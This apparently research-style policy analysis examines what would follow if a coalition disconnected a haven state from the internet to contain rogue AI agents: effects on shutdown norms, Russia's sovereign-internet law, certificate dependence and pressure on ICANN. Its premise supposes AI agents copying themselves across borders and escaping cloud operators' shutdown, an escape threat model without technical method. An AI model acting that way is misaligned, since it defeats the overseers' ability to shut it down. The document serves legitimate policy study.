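In resolution 32/13 (2016), the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate measures to block or disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law", and called on states to stop using them. That wording leaves room for measures that do not violate the law. The main treaty on civil and political rights allows states to restrict expression if the restriction is based in law and necessary for an aim such as national security or public order.

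A coalition could argue that its disconnection met these conditions because the danger was real, milder measures had failed and it would restore the links when the agents were gone. Iran's government could say the same about its blackouts, and the wording of the resolution would not settle who was right. Their conduct could distinguish them. Most governments that shut down networks during protests do not admit it. A coalition that announced its decision, named a legal basis and set an end date would be taking steps that governments hiding a crackdown usually avoid.

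The treaty requires each state to respect the rights of people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and governments disagree about how far that duty extends to people abroad. The coalition's lawyers might therefore find it easier to argue that the coalition owed the haven state's population nothing. That argument would set a worse precedent than the disconnection itself, because it would allow any state to cut off any foreign population without giving a reason.

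Campaigners would reject both arguments. #KeepItOn defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes electronic communications unusable for a particular population or place, regardless of who causes it. Access Now would add the coalition's members to its list of perpetrators, next to Israel, Russia and Thailand. Governments with long records of shutdowns could then quote a human-rights group against their critics.

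Whether those critics could go on condemning shutdowns depends partly on how many of them joined the coalition. The norm has a wide range of supporters:

- The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, issued a statement in 2025 against the growing acceptance of shutdowns in armed conflicts.
- The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights expressed concern about Tanzania's blackout during its October 2025 election and condemned Uganda's in January 2026.
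- In 2025 the court of the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, ruled that Senegal's shutdowns had been unlawful. It was the fourth shutdown case the court had heard since 2020.
- UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, warned in January 2026 that governments were increasingly cutting access during protests and elections, as RTTNews' *2024 Worst Year For Internet Shutdowns Since 2016* (2026) reported.

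An AI emergency would put the Freedom Online Coalition in the most awkward position, because its members include many of the wealthy democracies that would probably lead a disconnection. The two African bodies would be less affected, because a judge in the ECOWAS court could strike down a shutdown in Senegal regardless of what the United States or Germany had done to a haven state.

Inconsistency does not seem to stop governments from condemning shutdowns either. Kenya belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition and has blocked the messaging app Telegram during national school exams three years in a row. The other members issued their statement anyway. But hypocrisy could make a condemnation less effective. Schneier and Rosson credit international condemnation with some successes, recently in Mauritius and South Sudan. If the disconnection caused a few governments to ignore foreign criticism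 that would otherwise have led them to restore access, it would have done harm that would not show up in official speeches.

Governments that shut down the internet face pressure at home as well as criticism from abroad. Nepal blocked 26 platforms on 4 September 2025 after they failed to meet new registration rules. The protests that followed grew to include complaints about corruption. Security forces used lethal force against the protesters, and more than 75 people died in the unrest. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Lawsuits by local groups and a proposed ban on shutdowns in Bangladesh also depend mainly on people inside the country, who would still want their internet back whatever a foreign coalition had done.

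### How large the effect could be

The figures on neighbouring countries allow a rough and deliberately generous estimate. Access Now counts 100 countries where people have experienced a shutdown since 2016, which leaves roughly 90 without one. If disconnecting a haven state influenced each of these as much as a neighbour's shutdown appears to, and the whole 8.4-point difference came from imitation, about eight additional countries would have their first shutdown in the following year. Seven countries had their first in 2024 and another seven in 2025, so the yearly number would roughly double.

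The effect on the total would be much smaller. The seven newcomer countries had nine shutdowns in 2025, about 3% of the world's 313. Eight more newcomers at the same rate would add about ten. The true number would probably be lower, because much of the difference between countries with and without such neighbours must come from shared crises. It could be higher if governments pay more attention to a coalition of powerful states than to a neighbour.

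A count of shutdowns could also miss the most harmful result. Most shutdowns end within a day, but isolating a haven state might take months. If that made long national blackouts seem more acceptable, people could spend far more time offline even if the number of shutdowns stayed the same. Iran kept a blackout going for 88 days without outside encouragement, but few other governments have tried this on a national scale. An example that appeared to make long blackouts respectable might therefore influence their use more than it would the use of two-hour exam shutdowns.

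Once people had heard of rogue agents copying themselves across borders, any president could blame them for a shutdown, even if no coalition had cut a country off. A disconnection would add other governments' endorsement of cutting links as a response. Its effect should be measured against the same emergency without a disconnection, and is probably smaller than the effect of the emergency itself.

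### The comparison that would measure it

Researchers could start by comparing the yearly total with its earlier trend, but this would detect only a large effect. If shutdowns were independent events, a yearly count of 313 would typically vary by about 18 in either direction by chance. Shutdowns tend to cluster, so the real variation is larger, and an effect would have to add at least 35 shutdowns to stand out clearly. The records also change after publication. Schneier and Rosson gave a total of 296 for 2024, but Access Now has since revised it to 304, a correction nearly as large as the increase from 2024 to 2025.

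The number of newcomers would be a more sensitive measure. With seven expected, chance would typically change the count by two or three, so eight extra would be easy to detect.

A rise in shutdowns blamed on AI would not show that the disconnection had led to more shutdowns, because officials might be relabelling ones they would have imposed anyway. Comparing the number of shutdowns with the number of protests would help to check this. For example, a group of countries might have 2,000 large protests a year, with governments shutting down the internet during 40 of them. If the year after the disconnection also had 2,000 protests and 40 shutdowns, 15 of them blamed on rogue agents, the governments would only have changed their justification. If it had 55 shutdowns, something other than the number of protests would have produced the additional 15.

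To find out whether the disconnection led other governments to order their own shutdowns, researchers would need to know when the outbreak was first publicly reported and when the coalition acted. An increase in shutdowns that began with the reports and continued at the same pace after the disconnection would suggest that governments were responding to the AI scare. An increase that began only after the disconnection would be better evidence that it had set a precedent. The best countries to study would be ones where nobody had found any agents, since governments with infected networks might have a real reason to cut links. Among these, researchers could compare countries that coalition members had often criticized over shutdowns with countries that they had not. If the disconnection mattered because it weakened the coalition's authority to criticize shutdowns, they should increase more in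 the first group.

They would also have to save the evidence as it appeared. The Internet Society's record lists only "government action" as the trigger for 389 shutdowns since 2019, because nobody could confidently attribute them to a more specific motive. By late 2025, official acknowledgements of the older shutdowns were much harder to find, and some of the tools that had measured them no longer existed or no longer offered their early data. To find out whether governments had borrowed the coalition's reasons, a researcher would need the original orders and statements, copied before the governments could remove them.

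## Would states rebuild their networks to survive being cut off?

A government that saw a haven state lose its links might worry that it would be next. It could prepare by adopting sovereign routing, which keeps its traffic on networks it controls. The evidence on this is better than on copied shutdowns. Russia began preparing years before anyone tried to cut it off, and several research teams measured what happened when foreign companies left in 2022.

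### What a country would need

Sovereign routing would keep domestic services working in an isolated country, so a student there could still use her bank and her university's website. It would not help her open web pages abroad. It takes a lot of preparation, because a connection between two computers in the same city can depend on several things in other countries.

Traffic between two local providers sometimes leaves the country because it is cheaper to exchange it at a foreign hub. The state would need exchange points at home and some way to make providers use them. It would also need to know which lines cross its border, who runs them, and how to give all the operators the same instructions when those lines stop working.

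Domestic resolvers would need their own copies of the root zone and the country's domain records, and someone would have to keep those copies up to date. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argued that an older Russian plan to keep a domestic copy of RIPE NCC's address and routing databases made no technical sense because the originals change constantly.

Websites also need certificates from an issuer that browsers trust, and many certificates expire after about three months. If a country couldn't renew them, its websites could fail one by one even while every domestic cable still worked. Finally, the websites have to run on machines inside the country. *Russia's Plans for a National Internet*, an analysis by the American think tank New America (2019), described this as a steep challenge, but one that might be easier for Russia than for others because the material its government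 wants people to read is fairly narrow and most of it is already in Russian.

### Russia's law and the threat behind it

The plan to copy RIPE NCC's databases dates from 2014 and never reached parliament. In 2017 President Putin ordered a separate system of root servers that international organisations could not control, according to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна's *"Цифровий ГУЛАГ" від ФСБ* (2026). Two senators and a member of the lower house introduced a much broader bill in December 2018. The Jamestown Foundation's *Another Step Forward Toward ‘Sovereign’ Russian Internet* reported that it passed its first reading by 334 votes to 47.

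The sponsors said they were responding to a foreign threat. In their explanatory note, which New America translated, they blamed the "aggressive nature" of the United States' 2018 cybersecurity strategy. In the passage they quoted, the United States complained that Russia, Iran and North Korea had carried out cyberattacks without facing consequences likely to deter them. The passage does not mention disconnection. The sponsors still wanted infrastructure that would keep the Russian internet running if operators could not connect to foreign root servers. Lawmakers called the law insurance in case someone abroad shut off Russia's access, according to Asia-Plus' *Putin signs internet isolation bill into law* (2019).

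Russia's fear of being cut off may have been real. In *Building sovereignty in cyberspace*, the Swedish defence research agency FOI (2021) traced Russian policy largely to a deep sense of insecurity in Moscow about being under attack and lagging behind technologically. Edward Snowden's leaks worsened that insecurity by showing how much the United States and its allies could learn from their position on the global network. But Sergei Ivanov, an opposition member of the lower house, said the bill had nothing to do with protecting Russia from a foreign cutoff, and compared it to China's lists of banned websites and search terms. A person familiar with the drafting told a Russian news outlet that there was a secret list of threats that would trigger the new powers.

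Putin signed the law in May 2019, and it came into force that November. *Country Focus Report* (Markovski and Trepykhalin, 2021), a study for ICANN, describes its requirements. The state gives internet providers equipment to counter "threats", free of charge, and they must install it. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can take over the central management of public networks when it identifies a threat. Owners of lines that cross the border must tell Roskomnadzor what they use them for, and the government keeps a register of exchange points. The law also creates a national domain name system, which the largest providers had to use from January 2021.

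It also requires regular drills. The government scheduled four for 2019 and 2020 but held only one, in December 2019. The pandemic delayed two others, and the ministry cancelled the fourth because of changes in legislation. A state that expected to lose its foreign links would probably have tried harder to practise, since nobody can fully predict how thousands of independently run networks will react.

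### Why Russian routes survived 2022

The 2022 withdrawals tested Russia's progress toward a network that could survive being cut off. Trusin and colleagues found that five exchanges lost an average of about 11% of the Russian networks they had routes to, but the losses varied widely. The Australian and London exchanges, which had routes to far more Russian networks than the others, lost 3.1% and 3.7%. Amsterdam, Seattle and São Paulo each had routes to only a little over 400 Russian networks and lost between 14.5% and 18.7% of them. Pooling the entries from all five exchanges gives a loss of about 5%.

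Even this smaller figure may overstate the effect of the boycott. The study did not include a country at peace for comparison, so some of the loss could be normal turnover among small networks. Expelling a company from an exchange also did not remove it from the path, since the London exchange still advertised routes through Rostelecom and Megafon after dropping them.

Russia's sovereign internet law did little to keep these losses modest. Trusin and colleagues attribute the result to the many other transit providers that Russia could use after Cogent and Lumen left. Many of these were foreign companies still willing to carry Russian traffic. A government studying 2022 might therefore conclude that it should buy transit from more companies in more countries, which would tie its network more closely to the rest of the internet.

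Governments would draw a different lesson from a cutoff that worked in an AI emergency. Suppose a coalition included nearly all of a haven state's neighbours and carriers, and the country's foreign traffic fell by 95%. Other governments would see that having several suppliers helps little when all of them obey the same order, and they would have a stronger reason to make their domestic networks independent. A disconnection thorough enough to contain AI agents would therefore probably encourage sovereign routing more than the partial withdrawals of 2022 did.

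### Few website owners moved home

In *Where .ru?* (2022), Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues used daily records for every domain name under .ru and .рф, around five million at a time, to locate the machines behind them. The records run from June 2017 to 25 May 2022, three months after the invasion.

In 2017, 71% of the domain names already led to websites hosted entirely in Russia. That share barely changed until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and then it rose slightly. The share whose name servers were all in Russia rose from 67.0% in 2017 to 73.9% at the end of the study period, most clearly after the invasion. The government's campaign for a sovereign internet had made almost no difference to where people hosted their websites before the war.

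By one measure, Russian sites had become more dependent on foreigners. Name servers have names of their own, and by May 2022 almost a quarter of Russian domains relied on at least one server with a .com name, 7.5 percentage points more than in 2017. If an American company or court disabled such a name, a Russian site could become unreachable even if all its machines were in Moscow.

Domain owners moved when they had to. On 3 March the Swedish provider Netnod stopped serving 76,000 Russian domains, which quickly became fully dependent on name servers in Russia. The German company Sedo hosted 164,000 domains on 8 March. By late May 98% of them had left, many for a host in the Netherlands. Sanctioned organisations moved fastest. The share of their 107 domains with all name servers in Russia rose from about 61% to 94% in eight days.

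Most owners whose providers stayed did not move. The American company Cloudflare kept 94% of its 315,000 Russian domains and gained another 34,000. Jonker and colleagues saw little sign that owners moved their hosting to Russia in anticipation of being cut off, although Ukraine had publicly asked ICANN to delete the domains they were using. *Assessing Network Operator Actions to Enhance Digital Sovereignty and Strengthen Network Resilience*, a 2023 study, found that 66% of the Russian-owned domains hosted in Ukraine moved to Russia, but their owners also had good reason to leave a war zone.

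If people in the threatened country did not prepare for a cutoff, reading about a haven state is unlikely to make website owners elsewhere do so. Governments would have to force them, as Russia did in March 2022 when it ordered state-owned websites to use only domestic providers. *Where .ru?* covers only the first 90 days of the war, though, so its data could not show a slower shift.

### Certificates as the weak point

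Certificates are the clearest case of outside pressure producing a domestic substitute. Six of the ten largest issuers of certificates for Russian domains stopped issuing them after the invasion or the sanctions. The share of new certificates issued by Let's Encrypt, an American non-profit that gives them away, rose from 92% to more than 99%. Let's Encrypt is subject to American law, so a single order from Washington could have left most Russian websites without a valid certificate within months.

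The Russian digital ministry set up its own certificate issuer in March. Major browsers did not trust it, so the ministry told citizens to use an approved Russian browser or install the issuer's certificate by hand. By mid-May, Jonker and colleagues could find only 170 of its certificates in use, more than a fifth of them protecting sanctioned organisations. Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues checked 3,722 sites that the issuer claimed to have signed and found its certificates on 114 (*Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022*, 2023). On 46 of those 114 sites, a certificate from a trusted issuer had recently expired and not been renewed.

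Russia's certificate issuer shows that a state can offer a substitute for foreign certificates within weeks. But most sites had no reason to use it while Let's Encrypt was available, so at first it was more of a backup than a separate system.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that many Russian government websites had themselves blocked foreign visitors. In May 2022 they tested 542 working sites from 15 other countries. Of these, 136 were unreachable from all of those countries, and another 112 were open only to Russia and Kazakhstan. Many had closed to foreigners within four weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, probably to stop attacks that flood a site with traffic. The sites blocked visitors in so many different ways that the researchers thought the government had been unprepared, three years after it passed a law about this kind of threat.

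Websites also blocked Russian visitors. Of 8,763 popular sites that Ramesh and colleagues tested, 286 returned pages refusing them access, including dozens of news sites. Such restrictions can outlast their cause. Some services were still refusing visitors from Sudan after the United States relaxed its sanctions there in 2017, partly because companies face no penalty for blocking too much. Some services might likewise keep blocking a haven state after the coalition restored its links, which would give its government a reason to keep domestic substitutes that it had meant to be temporary.

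### Protection from outsiders, or control at home

The same equipment that protects a country from foreigners also gives its government power over its own citizens.

| What the state builds | What it protects against | What else the government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange points under state supervision | Loss of foreign hubs | Watch and redirect domestic traffic |
| Control of cross-border lines | Confusion when foreign links close | Close the links itself |
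| A national domain name system | Deletion of the country's domains | Delete names it dislikes |
| A state certificate issuer | Revoked or expired certificates | Impersonate websites to its own people |
| Domestic hosting | Foreign hosts leaving | Search or seize the machines |
| Filters inside providers' networks | Some attacks from abroad | Block or slow particular services |

Russia put most of its effort into censorship rather than into preparing to be cut off. Researchers saw it slow down Twitter in 2021, and its filters worked well. But by 2022 it had not prepared a certificate issuer that browsers would accept, and it improvised the defence of its government websites.

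Ramesh and colleagues had data from Psiphon, a tool that switches between methods to get around censorship. Within an hour on 16 March 2022, its Russian users went from almost entirely direct connections to mostly slower, indirect ones that are harder to block. The change reached the large fixed-line providers first and mobile carriers about ten minutes later, which suggests that the blocking was directed from one place.

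The government has since expanded its control. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) combined three sets of measurements and found sharp rises in disruptions, blocked platforms and censored websites since 2022. It argues that a longer shift towards filtering traffic with central equipment made this possible. Lidovky.cz's *Digitální doba temna. Kreml vypnul Rusům populární komunikátor i YouTube* (2026) reports that Roskomnadzor had the domains of YouTube, Telegram and WhatsApp removed from Russia's domain name system in February 2026. The sponsors of the 2019 law had presented a national name system as a way to keep websites reachable.

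A Russian law signed on 20 February 2026 obliges operators to cut off service when the security service, the FSB, asks. Eckel reported in *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* that Russian officials have also proposed a state-run virtual private network (VPN). Russians have widely used VPNs to get around censorship, which suggests the proposal is aimed at them rather than at a foreign blockade.

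Control at home would have been enough reason for Russia to build most of what it built. The threat of disconnection mainly gave the sponsors a more respectable argument, which they may not have needed, since Putin's party held a large majority. This doesn't prove that the foreign threat was only a pretext. A government can want both control at home and protection from disconnection, and an official worried about American power may sincerely see foreign news sites as part of the danger.

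### Iran, China and the United States' allies

Iran has more experience of foreign restrictions than Russia, including decades of American sanctions that led companies to refuse it service. It has built a national network that can carry domestic services while foreign links are closed. New America described it in 2019 as a relatively isolated "halal net" that Iran could use when it needed to. The network probably helped the government sustain its 88-day blackout in 2026, because banks and offices could do some of their work without foreign connections.

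Sanctions gave Iran a reason to build an independent network, but the government has closed its links mostly during protests and wars. Nobody can tell from the network's design which purpose came first. China had strictly controlled online content for more than a decade before 2019, and its government has the legal power to shut down the internet and reroute traffic. Russian officials studied both countries while looking for ways to block large parts of the internet and monitor people's communications, according to РБК-Україна's summary of Reuters reporting. They appear to have been more interested in controlling a population than in surviving a blockade.

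The United States' allies are a better test of how bystanders behave, because they generally do not want to censor their citizens and have had little reason to expect a cutoff. They are also more exposed than Russia was. Earlier research cited by Jonker and colleagues found that a few Western companies handled much of the hosting and e-mail in many countries, though Russia was an exception.

In 2025 some of these allies began to reduce their reliance on American software. The United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. In June 2025 Denmark's digital ministry said it would move its staff away from Microsoft's office programs. In January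 2026 the French government said its departments would replace American video-calling services with a French one.

These decisions suggest that bystanders can react to an event as small as one official losing e-mail. They also show that hedging need not fragment the internet. An official in Copenhagen who switches to a different word processor can still send letters to Washington. European governments have mostly changed their suppliers and left their border links alone. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* notes that attempts to limit routes to a country or region have largely failed so far.

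An alliance could still drift further. Ramesh and colleagues feared a "domino effect" in which Russia's success would encourage other governments to create local bubbles of information that outsiders could not easily monitor. They had no evidence that this was happening. Europe's choices since then look different, but European governments have not yet seen anyone cut a whole country off.

### Who would change course, and how quickly

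A simple calculation shows which governments a disconnection might influence. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* each year that others will cut it off, causing a loss *L*. Preparing would cost *C* a year, prevent a share *s* of that loss, and give the government extra control over its citizens, which it values at *B* a year. It should prepare if *psL* + *B* is greater than *C*.

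Suppose a country would lose $50 billion if it were cut off, and could avoid half of that loss by spending $200 million a year on preparation. If it puts the yearly chance of a cutoff at one in a thousand, preparing saves an expected $25 million a year, which is less than it would spend. If a haven state's disconnection raises its estimate to one in a hundred, the expected saving rises to $250 million a year and preparing becomes worthwhile.

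A government that values control at $300 million would already have built the system, so the disconnection would change little there. It would also change little for a close ally of the coalition whose estimate rose from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, because protection would still be worth only $50 million to it. The governments most likely to change course are those in between, which have little interest in censorship but have poor relations with the coalition or doubt they could remove rogue agents from their own networks.

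The coalition could keep *p* low for cooperative governments by disconnecting only those that had refused help. But this might not reassure every government. Russian lawmakers treated disconnection as a danger on the basis of an American document that did not threaten it.

Rebuilding has drawbacks beyond the cost of equipment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026) describes how concentrating web infrastructure inside Russia left it vulnerable to Ukrainian drones. A site with copies in several countries would lose less if one building burned. The government has also used its new powers to shut down the internet, and a source quoted by the Financial Times put the losses to businesses in Moscow alone at a billion roubles (about $10 million) a day. Governments that know about these problems may decide they would rather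 risk occasional foreign pressure than rebuild.

Preparing also takes a long time. Russia took roughly seven years to get from its first plan to a working legal requirement for a national name system, and even then its operators had hardly changed their habits. Emergency repairs can be much faster, as when sanctioned organisations moved their name servers in eight days, but a coalition would still face a haven state's network more or less as it was before the crisis. Other governments would respond through laws and budgets over the following years, so researchers who looked for an effect after a few months would probably find nothing.

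Gradual preparations for being cut off could make a later outbreak harder to contain. Many organisations rent computing power from a few large cloud companies. If rogue agents were running on one of those companies' servers, the company could switch them off without help from the customer's government. If a country moved this work onto domestic machines, the cloud company could not switch off agents running there. If the government also refused to act, disconnecting the country might be one of the few options left.

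## Would states leave ICANN and the registries for other bodies?

A country can keep its traffic on its own cables and still use the common root zone, so rebuilding a network at home need not affect the bodies that coordinate names and addresses. Opponents of disconnection fear that states would go further and replace ICANN and the registries with bodies they trust more. Some governments have wanted something like this for years but have so far stayed in the common system.

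### Why one root zone holds

Nobody can force a network to use ICANN's root zone. Operators choose which root their resolvers use, and can change it in a few minutes. *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024), whose signatories opposed top-down control of technical matters, says the internet has no centre of control because each network takes part "for its own reasons according to its own needs".

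Operators choose the same list because a name is most useful when it takes everyone to the same place. Suppose a Russian shop registers a name under a new top-level domain that only Russian resolvers recognise. Russia has more than 130 million internet users, according to a presidential official quoted in Rambler's *RIGF 2026* (2026). That is about 2% of the world's total, and the other 98% would get an error. The shop would need a second name under .ru or .com to reach them, and would have little use for the first. Economists call it a network effect when a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

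Network effects are weaker for the root zone than for many other systems because the zone is public. A rival manager could copy the whole list and add one entry, and its users could still reach every .com and .fr site. States would give up little by joining such a root, and doing so would barely divide the network. Problems would arise if ICANN and the rival later gave the same new name to different people. The more the lists differed, the more sites the rival's users would lose access to.

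ICANN's list is signed, which would also make switching to a rival harder. Resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures would reject the rival's changes until their operators installed its key. The operators would then be trusting whoever held that key to tell them where every name leads.

A rival address registry could not split off so gradually, because its own members would lose some of their traffic as soon as it assigned addresses already in use.

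### Control without leaving

In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, a summary of his 2017 book *Will the Internet Fragment?*, Mueller argues that network effects have defeated every attempt to break the internet's technical compatibility, including attempts to split the domain name system and to build national internets in Iran, Russia and China. He argues that they will continue to do so.

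Mueller thinks most of what people call fragmentation is "alignment", the effort to make a global network fit national borders. Governments filter content to match local law, require companies to store data locally, keep traffic routes inside the country and favour domestic suppliers. He finds the same pressure in Brazil, Germany, Australia, Britain and the United States, so he does not see it as limited to authoritarian governments. Alignment worries him because it reduces the value of a global network even if every computer still uses the same protocols.

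Russia's recent behaviour fits this account fairly well. The government now uses its national domain name system for censorship, but .ru is still in ICANN's root zone. According to Rambler, .ru grew by almost 253,000 names in 2025, to more than 6.1 million. The presidential official claimed that Russia was one of three countries to have achieved digital sovereignty. She cited its search engines, payment system, social networks and other domestic services, but not a separate root.

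Hill, a former senior official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reviewed Mueller's book in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*. He accepts the argument about network effects but disputes Mueller's view that states should have as little to do with the internet as possible. He thinks states will inevitably influence the network because most laws, and nearly all means of enforcing them, are national. Country domains such as .fr already follow national borders. The bodies Mueller prefers exclude many people because their discussions are mostly in English and require a lot of time and technical knowledge.

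As a remedy, Mueller proposes popular sovereignty for internet users across borders, which Budnitsky (2017), another reviewer, calls "net nationalism". Hill asks how users would take power from states, since most past changes of sovereignty involved violence.

Hill points out that ICANN is a Californian non-profit that must obey American law and courts. A government may therefore accept a single root zone but still object that one country can give orders to the organisation in charge of it. ICANN survived many challenges while it had a formal link to the US government, and Hill thought it remained to be seen how it would do after that link ended in 2016.

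Neither Mueller nor Hill was considering a country that others had disconnected. Network effects keep a country in the common system because it would lose contact with everyone else if it left. Once a coalition has cut off a haven state, that state has already lost most of this contact, so its government would lose little more by adopting a different root. Mueller's argument would then apply to bystander countries, which still have that contact to lose.

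### Russia's plan for a BRICS root

The most direct attempt to create a shared alternative came from Russia. In October 2017 its Security Council discussed a separate infrastructure for the BRICS countries, then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Meduza's *Russia's Security Council tells the government to develop a separate Internet* (2017) reports that President Putin told the government to draw up a proposal by 1 August 2018. The order, as quoted by the Indian think tank CAPS (2021), called for duplicate root servers independent of ICANN that could answer users' requests "in case of failures or targeted impacts".

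The officials cited American power as the reason. DW's *Is Russia building its own internet?* reports that the minutes of the meeting described the dominance of the United States and a few EU countries in internet regulation as a serious danger. An article that Lennox (2018) forwarded to a RIPE mailing list quotes Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, saying "We all know who the chief administrator of the global Internet is" and calling that administrator volatile.

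Russia was asking for a backup of ICANN's list, and Techdirt's *Russia Says Disconnecting From The Rest Of The Net 'Out Of The Question'* (2017) reported that it had ruled out leaving the global network. An exact copy of the list would not have split the internet. But experts told the Russian outlet RBC that moving users onto the duplicate servers would effectively create a separate internet, and a government that controlled the backup could edit it whenever it liked.

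The five countries do not appear to have ever run such a system together. Russia instead wrote a national domain name system into law in 2019. Mueller would have predicted this, though the other four governments may have seen no reason to trust a list managed from Moscow more than one managed from California. The plan does show that a government can want a rival root because of a threat that nobody has carried out.

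About two-fifths of the world's people live in the five countries, so a joint root would have had a much better chance of overcoming network effects than a Russian one. A disconnection that frightened India or Brazil would therefore matter more for ICANN's future than one that only confirmed Russia's suspicions.

### The ITU and the 2025 UN review

States that want more say over the internet have also tried to give the ITU a larger role. One of the resolutions that guide the ITU's internet work covers its role in managing "Internet resources, including domain names and addresses" (ITU, 2026). Hill wrote in 2017 that proposals for the ITU to replace ICANN had never won significant support and seemed to have faded. He used to work for the ITU and may be inclined to defend it, but later events have not proved him wrong.

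The dispute peaked in 2012, when governments revised the treaty on international telecommunications. Some wanted to add provisions on the internet, but others refused, and there have since been two versions of the treaty, from 1988 and 2012. Several of the arguments came up again during the United Nations' twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the meetings of 2003 and 2005 that set the terms for international discussion of internet governance.

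Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that followed the negotiations, reports that members of the G77, a bloc of developing countries, complained that governments and companies in rich countries increasingly made the decisions that affected them. The EU and others wanted to protect the existing model and make the IGF permanent. Late in the talks, negotiators argued over whether to add a segment for governments and settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else could take part.

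The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December 2025, made the IGF permanent and recognised that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. It also reaffirmed the summit's earlier agreements, one of which describes policy authority over public internet issues as "the sovereign right of States", in a passage that Hill quotes. Both camps could therefore find support in it. India thought the text was not ambitious enough, but CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* notes that nobody asked for a vote. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, the next review will be in 2035.

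The Assembly also stressed the importance of refraining from "Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access" and called for cooperation to prevent fragmentation. Resolutions of this kind are not binding, but if a coalition cut off a haven state, a government that wanted to replace ICANN could quote the coalition's own commitments against it and argue that the existing system protects only the countries that run it.

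The first test of the compromise was the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026, where member states set the ITU's work for the next four years. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) asked beforehand whether governments would respect the UN review or use the conference to expand the ITU's authority over the internet. ICANN staff identified two proposals to watch in a May briefing, transcribed in *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026).

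Some had suggested letting an ITU working group on internet policy, which only governments can join, discuss technical and operational matters and make recommendations. Its mandate keeps it out of the internet's day-to-day operation. The other proposal was a new treaty conference, possibly in 2028, which could reopen the 2012 dispute. ICANN has an interest in opposing both.

The published results give little cause for alarm. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the priorities that 179 member states agreed by consensus, including AI standards, children's safety and the resilience of cables. The list does not include domain names, addresses or a new treaty conference. It is only moderate evidence that the ITU's role stayed the same, because a short list could omit a change to a working group's mandate. The ITU's policy forum in September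 also avoided the subject. IT-Online's *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities* (2026) describes the forum's five non-binding opinions, on matters such as digital divides and space connectivity.

The Doha elections also made the ITU less attractive to some of ICANN's critics. Member states re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as Secretary-General. China and India won seats on the 48-member Council that governs the ITU between conferences, but Russia is not on the list in Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). If Russia moved its support from ICANN to the ITU, it would be backing a body where it currently has less influence than the United States.

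Governments can also gain power over the internet without changing who runs the root zone. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that they increasingly act through national security policy, criminal law and alliances, while ICANN and the IGF continue to function but have less influence. A disconnection ordered under emergency powers would be an extreme example. States might then care less about leaving ICANN, because the decision to disconnect would have been made outside it.

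### How the choice of executor changes the incentives

If ICANN removed a haven state's domain, every government would see that its own country's domain depended on ICANN's judgement of it. A rival root could directly remedy the removal by restoring the missing entry. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* explains that a country's domain is reserved for its internet community, so the domain would not be the government's to lose.

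An American court might order ICANN to act against its will. That would confirm Hill's point about ICANN's legal position, but instead of leaving, other governments could demand that ICANN move to another country or receive immunity from national courts. Reform would be easier, as long as the United States agreed to it.

RIPE NCC's members could use their usual procedure to adopt a policy that let the registry withdraw a haven state's addresses. Governments in the region might respond by setting up national registries. That would do little harm if the new registries kept their records consistent with everyone else's. Some Asian countries already have national registries that work under APNIC.

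If governments ordered transit companies to close a country's links, ICANN and the registries would not be at fault. A rival DNS root would not help that country, because domain names would still work and the problem would be the closed links. A sensible government elsewhere would buy transit from more countries or strengthen its domestic network instead of leaving ICANN.

Bystanders might not make this distinction. Russia asked for a BRICS root even though nobody had deleted a domain, and a government that sees Washington give orders to carriers may expect it to give orders to ICANN next. The coalition could reduce this fear by exempting ICANN and the registries in the order.

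The UN Security Council could order a disconnection without ICANN's help, because Article 41 of the UN Charter already allows it to tell member states to interrupt "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" with a country. Each state would then instruct its own carriers. Any of the five permanent members could veto the order, so this would not work if one of them were the target or wanted to protect it.

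An order from the Council would address part of the G77's complaint, because developing countries have some seats on it. A state would also find it harder to call the disconnection an American weapon. But somebody would have to examine the evidence, list the haven state's networks and decide when to reconnect them. Governments might give that work to the ITU, which has the staff and 194 member states. Its working group on internet policy would then find it hard to stay out of operational matters.

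If states set up an intergovernmental authority to decide which countries could be connected, ICANN would probably go on running the root zone alongside it, and the network need not fragment. The Internet Society would still regard this as a serious loss, since it wants decisions about connectivity kept out of politics. A G77 government might prefer it to having Washington and Brussels decide.

### From a disconnection to a shared rival root

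Several states could end up using a rival root, but only if a coalition of rich countries closed most of a haven state's links and frightened politicians also wanted its domain removed.

1. **ICANN removes the domain.** It would probably refuse, as it did in 2022, unless a court order or a new American law forced it to comply.
2. **The haven state restores the domain at home.** Its government tells providers to use a root list that contains the missing entry. This is easy to do, and the population has already lost most of the foreign contacts that would make it costly.
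3. **Friendly states adopt the same list.** Their banks and families may still need to reach sites in the haven state. But their operators could set resolvers to look up that one domain separately and take everything else from ICANN, which would solve the problem without a new root.
4. **Those states agree on a manager.** Somebody has to hold the signing key and settle disputes over names. Governments that resent depending on California may not want to depend on Moscow or Beijing either.
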